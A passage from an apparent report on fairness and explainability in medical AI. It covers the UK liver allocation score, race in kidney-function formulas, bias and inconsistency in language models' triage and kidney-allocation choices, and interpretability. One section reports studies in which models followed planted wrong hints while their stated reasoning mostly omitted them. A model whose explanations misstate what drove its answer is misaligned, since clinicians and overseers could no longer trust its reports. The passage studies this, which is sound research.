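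Two other changes show that the ranking depends on how the software is maintained. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes included an untested change that altered which liver patients appeared in the ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later. In May 2023, after discussion in its committees, the organisation set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the factor was statistically significant. It can therefore discount a factor despite the data when it sees a reason to, and it could treat age the same way.

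### No appeal against the score

Sarah Meredith joined the waiting list in July 2021 with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. She moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital, and two years later, aged 31, she was still waiting. Narayanan and colleagues recount a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2023, which reported that she had learned of the score by accident. She then found that no doctor could override it and that she could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest that he slightly overstated the problem, since a few very sick younger patients could score high enough.

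The written policy is consistent with the report about overrides. For patients with sudden liver failure, surgeons at different centres can agree to change the order. The rules for patients ranked by TBS include no such arrangement, although the policy refers in general terms to mechanisms for exceptional cases outside its guidelines.

Britain has a National Appeals Panel for liver transplants, but it only decides whether patients who do not meet the standard criteria may join the waiting list. Doctors have been able to apply to it on a patient's behalf since January 2011. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, the centre making the request cannot take part, and approval requires four votes. The panel looks for a better than even chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have either a more than 9 per cent risk of dying from liver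 disease within a year without a transplant, or a poor quality of life that treatment has not relieved.

Between 2011 and 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 requests. Of the 118 adults it admitted, 95 received a transplant, and 90 per cent of those were alive five years later. The other 23 did not, most often because they became too ill while waiting. Approval puts patients on the list without giving them priority, so those admitted as exceptions compete under the same rules as everyone else.

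The panel's record suggests that appeals against a score would be practical. The panel aims to decide ordinary cases within five working days and emergencies within 12 hours. That is too slow once a liver is available, but patients could appeal earlier, when they learn their scores. The number of appeals would be a greater difficulty, since the panel received about 15 requests a year, whereas hundreds of people on the list would have a reason to ask for a higher place. Each successful appeal would also move someone else down, and that person would not be there to object. An appeals body would need to allow appeals only on narrow grounds, such as a condition that the formula does not measure.

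In the meantime, doctors have helped patients with low scores by using livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support calls this freedom a "lifeline" for some of its members. But according to NHS Blood and Transplant, these livers have about twice the risk of failing. If centres use them mainly for young adults, the patients with the most years ahead of them will tend to receive the less reliable organs.

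### The case for the score

The scheme's defenders can point to fewer deaths. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how they tested the formula before it came into use. They fitted the two survival models to national records, then simulated who would have received livers in a separate group of patients under three rules: ranking by survival without a transplant, survival with one, or the difference between the two. They compared deaths on the list and years of life under each rule, and chose to rank patients by the difference.

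In the first two years after the launch, deaths on the list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining it, and survival after transplants did not get worse. Other researchers found that death rates on the list became more equal between age groups. People who think the patients in the greatest danger should come first can see the shift towards older people as a correction. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme to the BBC on this ground, saying that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another, which is true as long as the number of livers stays the same.

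The fall in deaths is less certain evidence for the formula itself. The scheme replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time, which Narayanan and colleagues suggest may have helped very sick patients in areas that had been short of livers. They also argue that the score may simply have measured need better than the older one. Predicted survival after a transplant, the new element, varied so little between patients that it hardly affected the ranking.

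The improvement has not lasted in every year either. The ninety-month review by NHS Blood and Transplant gives the share of adult patients who died or became too ill for a transplant:

| Time since joining the list | Before the scheme | Yearly groups since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Within two years | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

The best year was much better than any before the scheme, and the worst was slightly worse. These ranges do not show that the score stopped working, because the pandemic disrupted transplants and deaths also depend on how many livers are available. The share of patients who received a transplant within a year varied from 59 to 74 per cent, and was 61 per cent for those who joined in 2023/24. A fairer test would simulate the old and new rules on the same recent patients and donors, as the developers did before the launch, and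 would also count life beyond five years.

### Whether the age effect has been fixed

By early 2026 the problem had been acknowledged but not fixed. NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme to decide, according to the British Liver Trust, whether to keep or change it. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response published by several charities in April 2025, asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for its details to be shared openly.

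The review committee's draft recommendations went well beyond new weights. According to PSC Support's reply of 29 September 2025, the committee advised against using age as an "unadjusted variable" and linked the long waits of the charity's patients to the weight on age. It also proposed an appeals process for priority, a tool for calculating scores, and measures of need that could include quality of life. It favoured a simpler scheme that would rank patients with cancer and variant syndromes in the same list as other patients and give extra points for some diagnoses. PSC Support agreed with most of this but complained that earlier changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years after the committees agreed them.

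Four days after that reply, the current allocation policy took effect, with age still among the inputs. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported to the liver committee that statisticians were still examining the likely impact of the recommendations. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, then announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who had helped expose the cancer error, would lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford. The announcement gave no date for a new score.

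The wording about age allows quite different remedies, and Narayanan and colleagues discuss three. One is for developers to collect better data, including longer follow-up, which would let them count more of a young patient's future. But predictions are less certain further into the future, and as the invented patients showed, even a ten-year limit might leave the ranking unchanged. With no limit, the ranking could shift strongly towards young patients.

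The second remedy is to keep the predictions and require that each age group receive roughly an agreed share of livers. This would make the moral choice visible, though someone would have to defend the shares. The third is to remove age from the formula. Neither the American scheme nor that of Eurotransplant, which covers several European countries, gives priority by age. Removing age would be easy to explain, but the score would then understate the danger to older patients, as MELD does, and some who would have received a liver under the present rule would die waiting.

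Narayanan and colleagues dislike the third option, deleting age, because they think the score's main fault is what it predicts, not which inputs it uses. The figures support their view that the benefit would be limited, since the score would still not count any year after the fifth. Deleting age would reduce the age gap, though, because most of that gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which depends heavily on age. Before choosing, the committee could publish, for each version of the score, how many patients in each age group would die on the list and how many years of life the livers would provide.

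## How unintended criteria enter a decision

The British liver score gave older adults an advantage largely as a side effect of its five-year limit. Unintended criteria can also enter a decision through a model's target, an input to a formula, the wording of a patient's notes, the moral priorities a language model learned in training, or chance. Ordinary accuracy tests miss most of these, so a hospital has to check for each one separately.

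### Cost as a proxy for need

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex illnesses and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used program of this kind. The program predicted each patient's future health-care costs, which are an imperfect proxy for need. Sick people cost more to treat, but Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on white patients.

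A little algebra shows the effect. Let N be a patient's need and a the fraction of it that turns into spending, so that cost is

C = aN.

If a patient's cost equals their need multiplied by their level of access to care, a, then a program that selects everyone whose cost exceeds c selects those whose need exceeds c/a. If c is 8, patients with full access (a = 1) qualify once their need passes 8, while patients with poorer access (a = 0.8) qualify only once it passes 10. The second group would have to be sicker to qualify even if the model predicted cost perfectly.

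Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in real records. At the same risk score, Black patients had considerably more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients. In a simulation, removing the disparity raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase shows how large the fault was, but it was not measured after an actual correction.

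Comparing how ill different groups of patients are at the same score can reveal a bad proxy, provided the comparison uses a measure the model did not predict, such as blood pressure or blood sugar. The correction is to change the target. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the disparity fell by 84 per cent. But a new target can have a milder form of the same fault. A count of diagnoses, for example, includes only illnesses that a doctor has found, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are.

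### Race in kidney-function estimates

Laboratories use a patient's creatinine level to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, a measure called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). Researchers adjusted the formulas for race because some studies had found higher creatinine in people who identified as Black, according to HCPLive. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that the adjustment made a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than those of a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex.

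A widely used 2009 formula for estimating kidney function (eGFR) deliberately multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which had an unintended effect on transplants. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time for a kidney when their eGFR falls to 20. A white patient with an eGFR of 18 qualified, but a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same blood test result, had an eGFR of 20.9 and did not qualify.

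Anyone could have found the effect of race by changing only the race entry and checking whether the patient still qualified. The American transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022, and from January 2023 it had hospitals correct Black candidates' waiting times. The median correction added 1.7 years, according to UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network.

The remedy seems to have helped. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports a study linking the policy to higher transplant rates among Black patients. The American Kidney Fund, a patient charity, puts the gain at about five more transplants per 1,000 listings and says more than 21,000 people received extra waiting time. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in those years may explain part of the gain.

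*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one. Of the rest, 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed as proof, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the transplant list, and nine had died. Correcting a formula is quick, but compensating people for its past effects depends on records that may no longer exist.

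### Why deleting age or race often fails

Removing race, age and sex from the inputs, as the kidney story might suggest, would not have fixed the cost model, which already excluded race. The disparity came from the model's target, and past spending and past visits were enough to reproduce it. Deleting age from the British liver score would likewise leave the five-year limit in place.

Deletion can also make a prediction worse for the people it is meant to protect. Inker and colleagues (2021), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared several formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, were:

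| Formula | Error for Black patients |
|---|---|
| With the race adjustment | 3.7 too high |
| Same formula, adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low |
| New formula, fitted without race | 3.6 too low |

Simply deleting the race adjustment produced the largest error of the three. Refitting the formula without race halved that error but overestimated kidney function in other patients by 3.9. An estimate that is too low may help a patient by putting her on the transplant list sooner, but it may also lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, narrowed the difference between the groups. Measuring kidney function better corrects the problem more completely than any decision about race, though it costs more.

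The opposite remedy was right for MELD, the American liver score. Version 3.0 added points for women because creatinine understated how ill they were. The test in both cases is whether the same number indicates the same degree of illness in each group.

Hospitals also need to keep a record of the attribute they have removed, or they cannot tell whether the removal worked. The transplant network took race out of the eGFR calculation but still monitors results for Black candidates. The measures in its monitoring report (OPTN, 2024) include how many join the waiting list before they need dialysis, their eGFR when they join, and how many die waiting.

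### The patient's description

A language model has no fixed list of inputs, so any detail in a patient's notes may affect its advice. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. They gave each case 32 patient backgrounds, changing details such as race, income, housing and sexuality while keeping the clinical facts identical. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the researchers compared the answers with physicians' judgments and with each model's answers to the same case without the background details.

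The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the cases warranted, according to TechTarget. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. Bias can mean too much care as well as too little. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric referral for a patient with chest pain may lead doctors to overlook the cause of the pain.

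Newer models do not necessarily do better. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which need the same test.

Swapping one attribute at a time shows that a label changed the advice, but doctors still have to judge whether it should have. Homelessness, for example, can be a good reason to admit someone who has nowhere to recover. The test may also exaggerate some effects. If a note on a sprained ankle mentions the patient's sexuality, a reader may assume that it matters, and the mention may affect a model's answer in the same way. A single changed answer also proves little, because a model's answers can vary even when the case stays the same. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*,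 a study of Chinese models, dealt with this by running every version of each case 25 times.

Hospitals can try to correct the bias by instructing the model to ignore a patient's background. This reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67 per cent of cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. They can also remove demographic labels from the notes before the model reads them, but an address, a pronoun or a prescription may reveal the same information. Some of this information is also medically necessary, since a model that does not know a patient's sex may fail to consider pregnancy.

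### Moral priorities in the kidney experiments

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured the priorities that language models apply when they choose between patients. The researchers gave the models the same imaginary choices, each between two patients for one kidney, that earlier researchers had given to members of the public. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which developers have since replaced.

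In the simplest experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. In nine of the 14 pairs, they differed in only one of these. The models mostly agreed with the public that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney. They disagreed over dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer.

Differences were larger when the models had to weigh one attribute against another. The researchers constructed eight patients by varying age (30 or 70), alcohol use (one drink a month or five a day), and health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). They compared all 28 pairs of patients and ranked the patients by how often each won. Testing a model on a small simulated population in this way can reveal its priorities even when nobody can read them in its code.

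The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, so they would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. The participants sometimes preferred the older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In another set of choices, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less weight to time on the waiting list.

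The models also hardly ever chose a coin flip when the researchers offered it as a third option, while people used it across most of the pairs. Changing the option to "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference. Without a third option, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of the models' answers. A doctor who asked one of these models would get a firm answer, with no sign that people disagree on the question.

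Dickerson and colleagues then tried to correct the priorities by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 3,960 choices made by 132 people and tested four smaller models on other choices by the same people.

| Model | Correct predictions before | After | With the coin flip: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
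| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree (no language model) | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Fine-tuning moved the models' choices much closer to people's. It also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip a coin in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped one.

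In the last row of the table, a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions about the patients) did about as well as the best fine-tuned model. This casts doubt on the whole approach, because a transplant service that wants to follow the public's priorities can instead put them in a short formula that people can read and debate. The participants also came mostly from Western, educated populations, and other people may not share their priorities.

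### Newer models and patients' responsibility for illness

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, an August 2026 paper by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, found that newer language models show nearly the opposite of the excessive decisiveness that *Who Gets the Kidney?* might suggest. All three researchers also worked on that study. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 19 versions.

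The two patients in these scenarios had the same chance of recovery. The only difference was that Patient B had once smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs, which may have contributed to the kidney failure. The models and the human participants could give the kidney to either patient or decide at random.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave it to Patient A, who had no such habit | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |
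| Decided at random | about 29% | 82.6% overall |
| Unfair to decide by B's habit (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| B's own fault not to get the kidney (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 2.9 |

In a related set of scenarios, models rated patients' responsibility for the habit itself at 4.43 out of 5, and people rated it at 4.42. Hosseini and colleagues call the difference between this shared judgment and the models' choices the "judgment-consequence gap."

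However, when the patient had no way of learning that the habit was dangerous, the models' rating of responsibility for the kidney failure dropped from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7, while people's ratings barely changed. In those cases the models differed from people in how responsible they judged the patient to be, as well as in what followed from that judgment.

The two papers' findings are more consistent than they first appear. In the earlier experiments, patients differed in age or health, or in drinking that a model could take as a sign of a worse outlook. The later scenarios ruled out any medical difference, so patients differed only in blame, and most models did not act on it. A patient's drinking can therefore count heavily or not at all, depending on the case description.

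Many doctors and ethicists would agree with the models' choices here, since treating people according to need rather than blame is a respectable principle. Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the public is right. But the rule depends on the choice of model and its settings. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 32.8 per cent of cases without reasoning and 1.7 per cent with it. Hospitals may turn reasoning off to save money or time, and few would expect that to change their policy on patients who used to smoke.

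A hospital can find such differences by testing its exact configuration on a set of invented patients before using it and after every update. The safest correction is to leave the ranking to an openly agreed formula and use the language model only to collect the facts the formula needs. Even then, the model may describe one patient more sympathetically than another.

### Wording, order and repetition

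A model with stable priorities could still give inconsistent answers. Dickerson and colleagues repeated their 14 kidney choices with changes that should not matter. They asked each question in a fresh chat, shuffled the questions, or described Patient B before Patient A. The table shows in how many of the 14 choices a model's preferred patient changed.

| Model | Fresh chat each time | Questions shuffled | Patients swapped |
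|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the changes involved patients with different numbers of dependents, where the models had no consistent preference to begin with. But a fresh chat also changed some priorities in the experiment with eight patients. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but reversed that order in a fresh chat. When age and drinking favored different patients, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient was listed first in a fresh chat. This is worse than a lottery because anyone who controls the order of the list can control the result.

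Unintended criteria also affect the newer models. In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent when each question was asked in a separate chat. When the third option was changed from "decide randomly" to "decline to choose", its share fell from 79 to 59 per cent among the five models they tested. The second drop is partly reasonable, because declining leaves the kidney unassigned.

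Examples meant to help can also have unpredictable effects. Harvard Magazine reports that when Isaac Kohane gave the models in his triage experiment sample decisions to follow, GPT-4 became more consistent and agreed with him more often, while Claude became less consistent and agreed with him less often.

Repeating a query measures the purely random part of this variation. If a model chooses Patient A with probability q each time, two runs disagree with probability

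2q(1 − q).

At q = 0.9, that is 18 per cent, so nearly one patient in five could get a different result from a second run. Taking the majority of five runs reduces the figure to under 2 per cent, if the runs are independent. But a majority vote cannot remove an effect of order if all five runs use the same order, so the hospital has to vary the order too. A majority vote also doesn't remove bias, and may strengthen it. If a model slightly favours richer patients, the vote may favour them almost every time.

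### Bias and inconsistency among clinicians

Doctors show similar faults in similar tests. Schulman and colleagues (1999) showed 720 American physicians recorded interviews with actors who played patients with chest pain. The actors followed the same script but differed in race and sex. Physicians referred 90.6 per cent of the white men, white women and Black men for a test of the heart's arteries, but 78.8 per cent of the Black women. The study is old, and doctors may treat real patients differently from actors on video, but the method is the same as swapping labels in a written case.

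Doctors are also inconsistent in ways that have nothing to do with the patient. Linder and colleagues (2014) found that the odds of American primary care doctors prescribing an antibiotic for coughs, colds and similar infections were 26 per cent higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. This is probably because tired doctors find it easier to write a prescription than to explain why the patient doesn't need one. Earlier work cited by Dickerson and colleagues found that people also change their minds when they answer kidney questions repeatedly.

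The studies used different cases and asked for different decisions, so their figures can't be used to tell whether doctors or AI systems are more biased. Omar and colleagues also used a physician's view of what a case requires as a baseline, which is weak evidence of how a busy doctor would treat the same patient at the end of a shift. A fair comparison would give doctors and AI systems the same cases, swap the same labels, and measure how often their recommendations changed.

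That comparison is much easier to run on an AI system. Omar and colleagues could ask for 1.7 million recommendations, and a model in a fresh chat has no memory of the other versions of a case. A doctor who sees the same case twice will probably recognise it, which is why each physician in an experiment like Schulman's can judge only one version. Researchers can therefore learn that physicians as a group treat Black women differently, but they can rarely find out whether a particular patient's doctor does. A hospital can and should test an AI system for such differences before using it on patients.

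## Explaining a decision to patients and clinicians

People use the word "transparency" for three things: showing how an AI system treats groups of patients, telling a refused patient what counted against her, and publishing the rule the system follows. A system can offer any one of these without the others. For example, swapping labels shows a hospital how the system treats groups, but it does not tell a patient why she was refused.

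| Kind of transparency | Who needs it most | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the rule and its goal | The public, patient groups, clinicians choosing a system | The target, the inputs, the threshold and who set them | Effects that appear only when someone applies the rule to patients |
| Explaining one result | The patient and her clinician | Wrong or missing facts, grounds for an appeal | Unfairness between groups, because each refusal can look reasonable on its own |
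| Letting outsiders test the system | Auditors, regulators, researchers | Bias, absurd results, sensitivity to irrelevant details | A mistake in one patient's record |

People affected by the British liver score needed a published design, a way to test the score, and an explanation of their own results. Because the five-year limit was published, a patient group could foresee the age effect, and outsiders later demonstrated it with a public calculator. Neither the published limit nor the calculator explained Sarah Meredith's own result to her.

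Clinicians need an explanation to decide whether to follow the system's output. A doctor needs to know which facts the system used and whether her patient resembles the people in its tests. For example, if the system has not received yesterday's scan, she may have a reason to override it that the patient could not have spotted.

### What a refused patient needs to know

Suppose a 71-year-old woman has had a stroke, and her doctor asks an insurer to pay for three weeks in a rehabilitation hospital. The insurer's model predicts the chance that a patient will return home after rehabilitation, and the insurer pays if the chance is at least 50 per cent. Hers is 42 per cent, so it refuses. A letter telling her that the request "does not meet the criteria" would give her nothing to work with. A useful one would start with the factors that counted (all the figures are invented):

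| Fact in her record | Effect on her score |
|---|---|
| Starting score for every patient | +0.60 |
| Aged 71 | −0.20 |
| Cannot walk unaided | −0.50 |
| Lives alone | −0.60 |
| Speech unaffected | +0.38 |
| Total | −0.32 |

The model converts the total, s, into a chance with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

A total of zero gives 50 per cent, so she missed the threshold by 0.32.

The letter should then tell her what would have changed the result. Without the deduction for living alone, her total would be 0.28 and her chance 57 per cent, enough for approval. This is the most valuable line in the letter, because her daughter moved in after the stroke and nobody updated the record. Without the deduction for age, her chance would still have been only 47 per cent, so her age alone did not decide the result. These comparisons describe the model's behaviour and do not show that her daughter's company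 will help her recover.

The figure of 42 per cent is also less certain than it looks. If the records contain only 60 earlier patients much like her, of whom 25 went home, the true chance for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 54 per cent. Because that range includes the threshold, the insurer has good reason to have a clinician look at her case.

Finally, the letter should explain how to contest the refusal: where to send the correction, who will consider it and by when, whether that person can override the score, and whether she can stay in her hospital bed in the meantime.

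If the letter also states the model's goal, her doctor may object to that goal. The model predicts who will go home, but the insurer should want to know how much rehabilitation changes a patient's chance of going home. A patient whose chance rises from 10 to 42 per cent gains far more than one whose chance rises from 85 to 90 per cent, yet only the second qualifies. The explanation of her result could therefore be accurate in every detail even if the rule is a bad one.

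### Interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations

The stroke score and MELD are interpretable models, meaning that a person can follow their calculations from inputs to output. The calculation is itself the explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model did. A black-box model is one that people cannot follow, either because it has too many parts or because its owner keeps it secret. Developers use a second method to explain its results afterward.

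LIME, a common method for explaining a black-box model's decisions, creates many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The formula approximates the model for patients similar to this one and may be wrong for others.

SHAP, another common method, divides a prediction among the patient's characteristics. Suppose a model gives a risk of death of 10 per cent when it knows nothing about a patient, 20 per cent if it knows only that she has kidney failure, 15 per cent if it knows only that her blood pressure is low, and 45 per cent if it knows both. SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages the increase that each one brings:

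kidney failure: ½[(20 − 10) + (45 − 15)] = 20 points

low blood pressure: ½[(15 − 10) + (45 − 20)] = 15 points

The shares add up to the full 35-point rise. But they don't show that 20 of those points arise only because she has both problems at once, which a doctor would want to know.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) also points out that both methods show which inputs influenced a prediction but not what association the model learned, which can make a crude shortcut look like human reasoning. SHAP could have shown that asthma lowered the risk predicted by the 1990s pneumonia model, but a doctor would still have had to work out that intensive treatment was the cause.

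### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

Language models offer explanations in ordinary language, and many write out a "chain of thought", a series of steps that ends in the answer. But a model generates these explanations in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the answer. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and a medically correct reason can still be unfaithful.

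One way to test a model's explanation is to change the question and see whether the reasoning changes too. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice medical questions in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not reflect the edit in 72.9 per cent of such cases.

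This figure does not mean that the models were wrong 72.9 per cent of the time, because two clinicians who checked 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible for nearly all of them. A model might also have processed a change and rightly ignored it without comment. Two other tests by Xu and colleagues avoid this problem. In one, they deleted, altered or reordered steps in the reasoning and had the model continue from there, and accuracy hardly changed. In the other, models had to answer at once, without writing any steps, and typically did about as well.

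Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" because it does not drive the answer, but they do not claim that it misdescribes what does. Most of the models they studied were small, and none is among today's strongest.

Afolabi and colleagues tested larger commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. For each step of its reasoning, a model had to quote the supporting passage from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, and the answer changed only about 10 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the stated reasoning doesn't reflect how the models reached their answers, because an exam case often contains several clues to the same diagnosis.

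Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint in its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | About half the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

Here the researchers knew what had changed the answers, but most of the explanations left it out. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could sway a model as a hint does, since models also tend to repeat errors in a clinician's notes. A doctor who read only the model's explanation might then think it had reached the same diagnosis independently.

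An AI system's accuracy does not show that the reasons it gives are reliable. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on clinical questions, correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. This may be because a model can give a familiar answer without needing the steps it writes down.

Patients may also find it hard to tell good explanations from bad ones. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate three models' answers to 30 real patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and potential harm, but the lay people rated all three about equally well. The lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians had rated them more accurate and complete.

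A doctor can check the reasons a model gives for its advice. If the model advises against a drug because the patient's potassium is high, she can look up the potassium level and the guideline to see whether the advice is justified. To learn whether the potassium level affected the advice, the hospital can rerun the case with a normal level, repeating the test several times because the model's answers vary.

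### Must a high-stakes system be interpretable?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an after-the-fact explanation of a black box model must be wrong for some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. A doctor cannot tell whether her patient is one of those cases. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts such as age and blood test results, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

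Her argument is convincing for priority scores, which use inputs of this sort. In the kidney experiments, a decision tree predicted people's choices about as well as the best fine-tuned language model. Her argument is harder to apply to systems that read scans or free text. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu note in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* that an interpretable version of a language model may be impossible. A readable formula can also contain a serious fault for years, as the liver score did.

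The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He would put proven accuracy ahead of explanation, because doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu agree, and give statins and paracetamol as examples of such treatments. Paracetamol fits, but statins are a poor example because researchers know well how they lower cholesterol.

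The comparison with drugs has limits, however, because a company can update a model at any time after its trial, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. Few AI systems that choose treatments have the trial evidence that London's argument requires. Accuracy in the available data can also mislead, as it did with the pneumonia model. Researchers found that fault by reading the model. A trial might have caught it too, but only by exposing patients to it. Accuracy also can't show whether a ranking rule is fair, or help a patient whose record is wrong.

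Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, who are all affiliated with the University of Oxford, propose that approval should depend on the risk of introducing a system, whether or not anyone can interpret it. A hospital would apply three tests:

- Technical robustness: is there a sound scientific reason to expect the system to do this job?
- Feasibility: what could go wrong in this hospital, from incompatible equipment to biased data, and can staff prevent it?
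- Harms and benefits: how likely and how serious is each, and how uncertain are the estimates?

The hospital would reject a system whose risks outweighed its expected benefits and place the others in one of three classes:

| Risk class | What it requires | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal ("standard use") | Monitoring after introduction, with little human oversight | Writing discharge summaries, reading scans |
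| Moderate ("innovative use") | Approval by an ethics committee, human oversight, a comparative study such as a randomised trial | Emergency triage, allocating livers |
| High ("experimental use") | Approval by an ethics committee, human oversight, early studies of safety and usefulness | Choosing embryos for fertility treatment |

This is a sensible way to match the evidence to the danger, but the details are weak. The proposal deliberately sets no numerical boundaries between the classes, so two hospitals could classify the same system differently. Its formula multiplies probability by severity and uncertainty, which it defines as 1 divided by confidence. This is cautious for harms, but the formula also applies to benefits, so halving the confidence in a benefit doubles its weight. It would make more sense to multiply benefits by confidence.

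The liver example also fits poorly with the main argument. The proposal has no general requirement for transparency, but its technical test for liver allocation includes the transparency of the decisions. That exception is right because, as Primc argues, ranking patients requires more explanation than advising a single patient.

Defenders of black boxes add that doctors' reasoning is opaque too. The doctors who prescribed more antibiotics late in a session probably did not record fatigue as a reason. People often sincerely give reasons that were not the real ones, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect explanation only from software. But software is easier to test than a doctor, so it is reasonable to expect more testing of it. The stroke patient could also tell a doctor that her daughter had moved in and watch the doctor reconsider, whereas with a score she needs someone who has the power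 to correct the entry.

### European rights to an explanation

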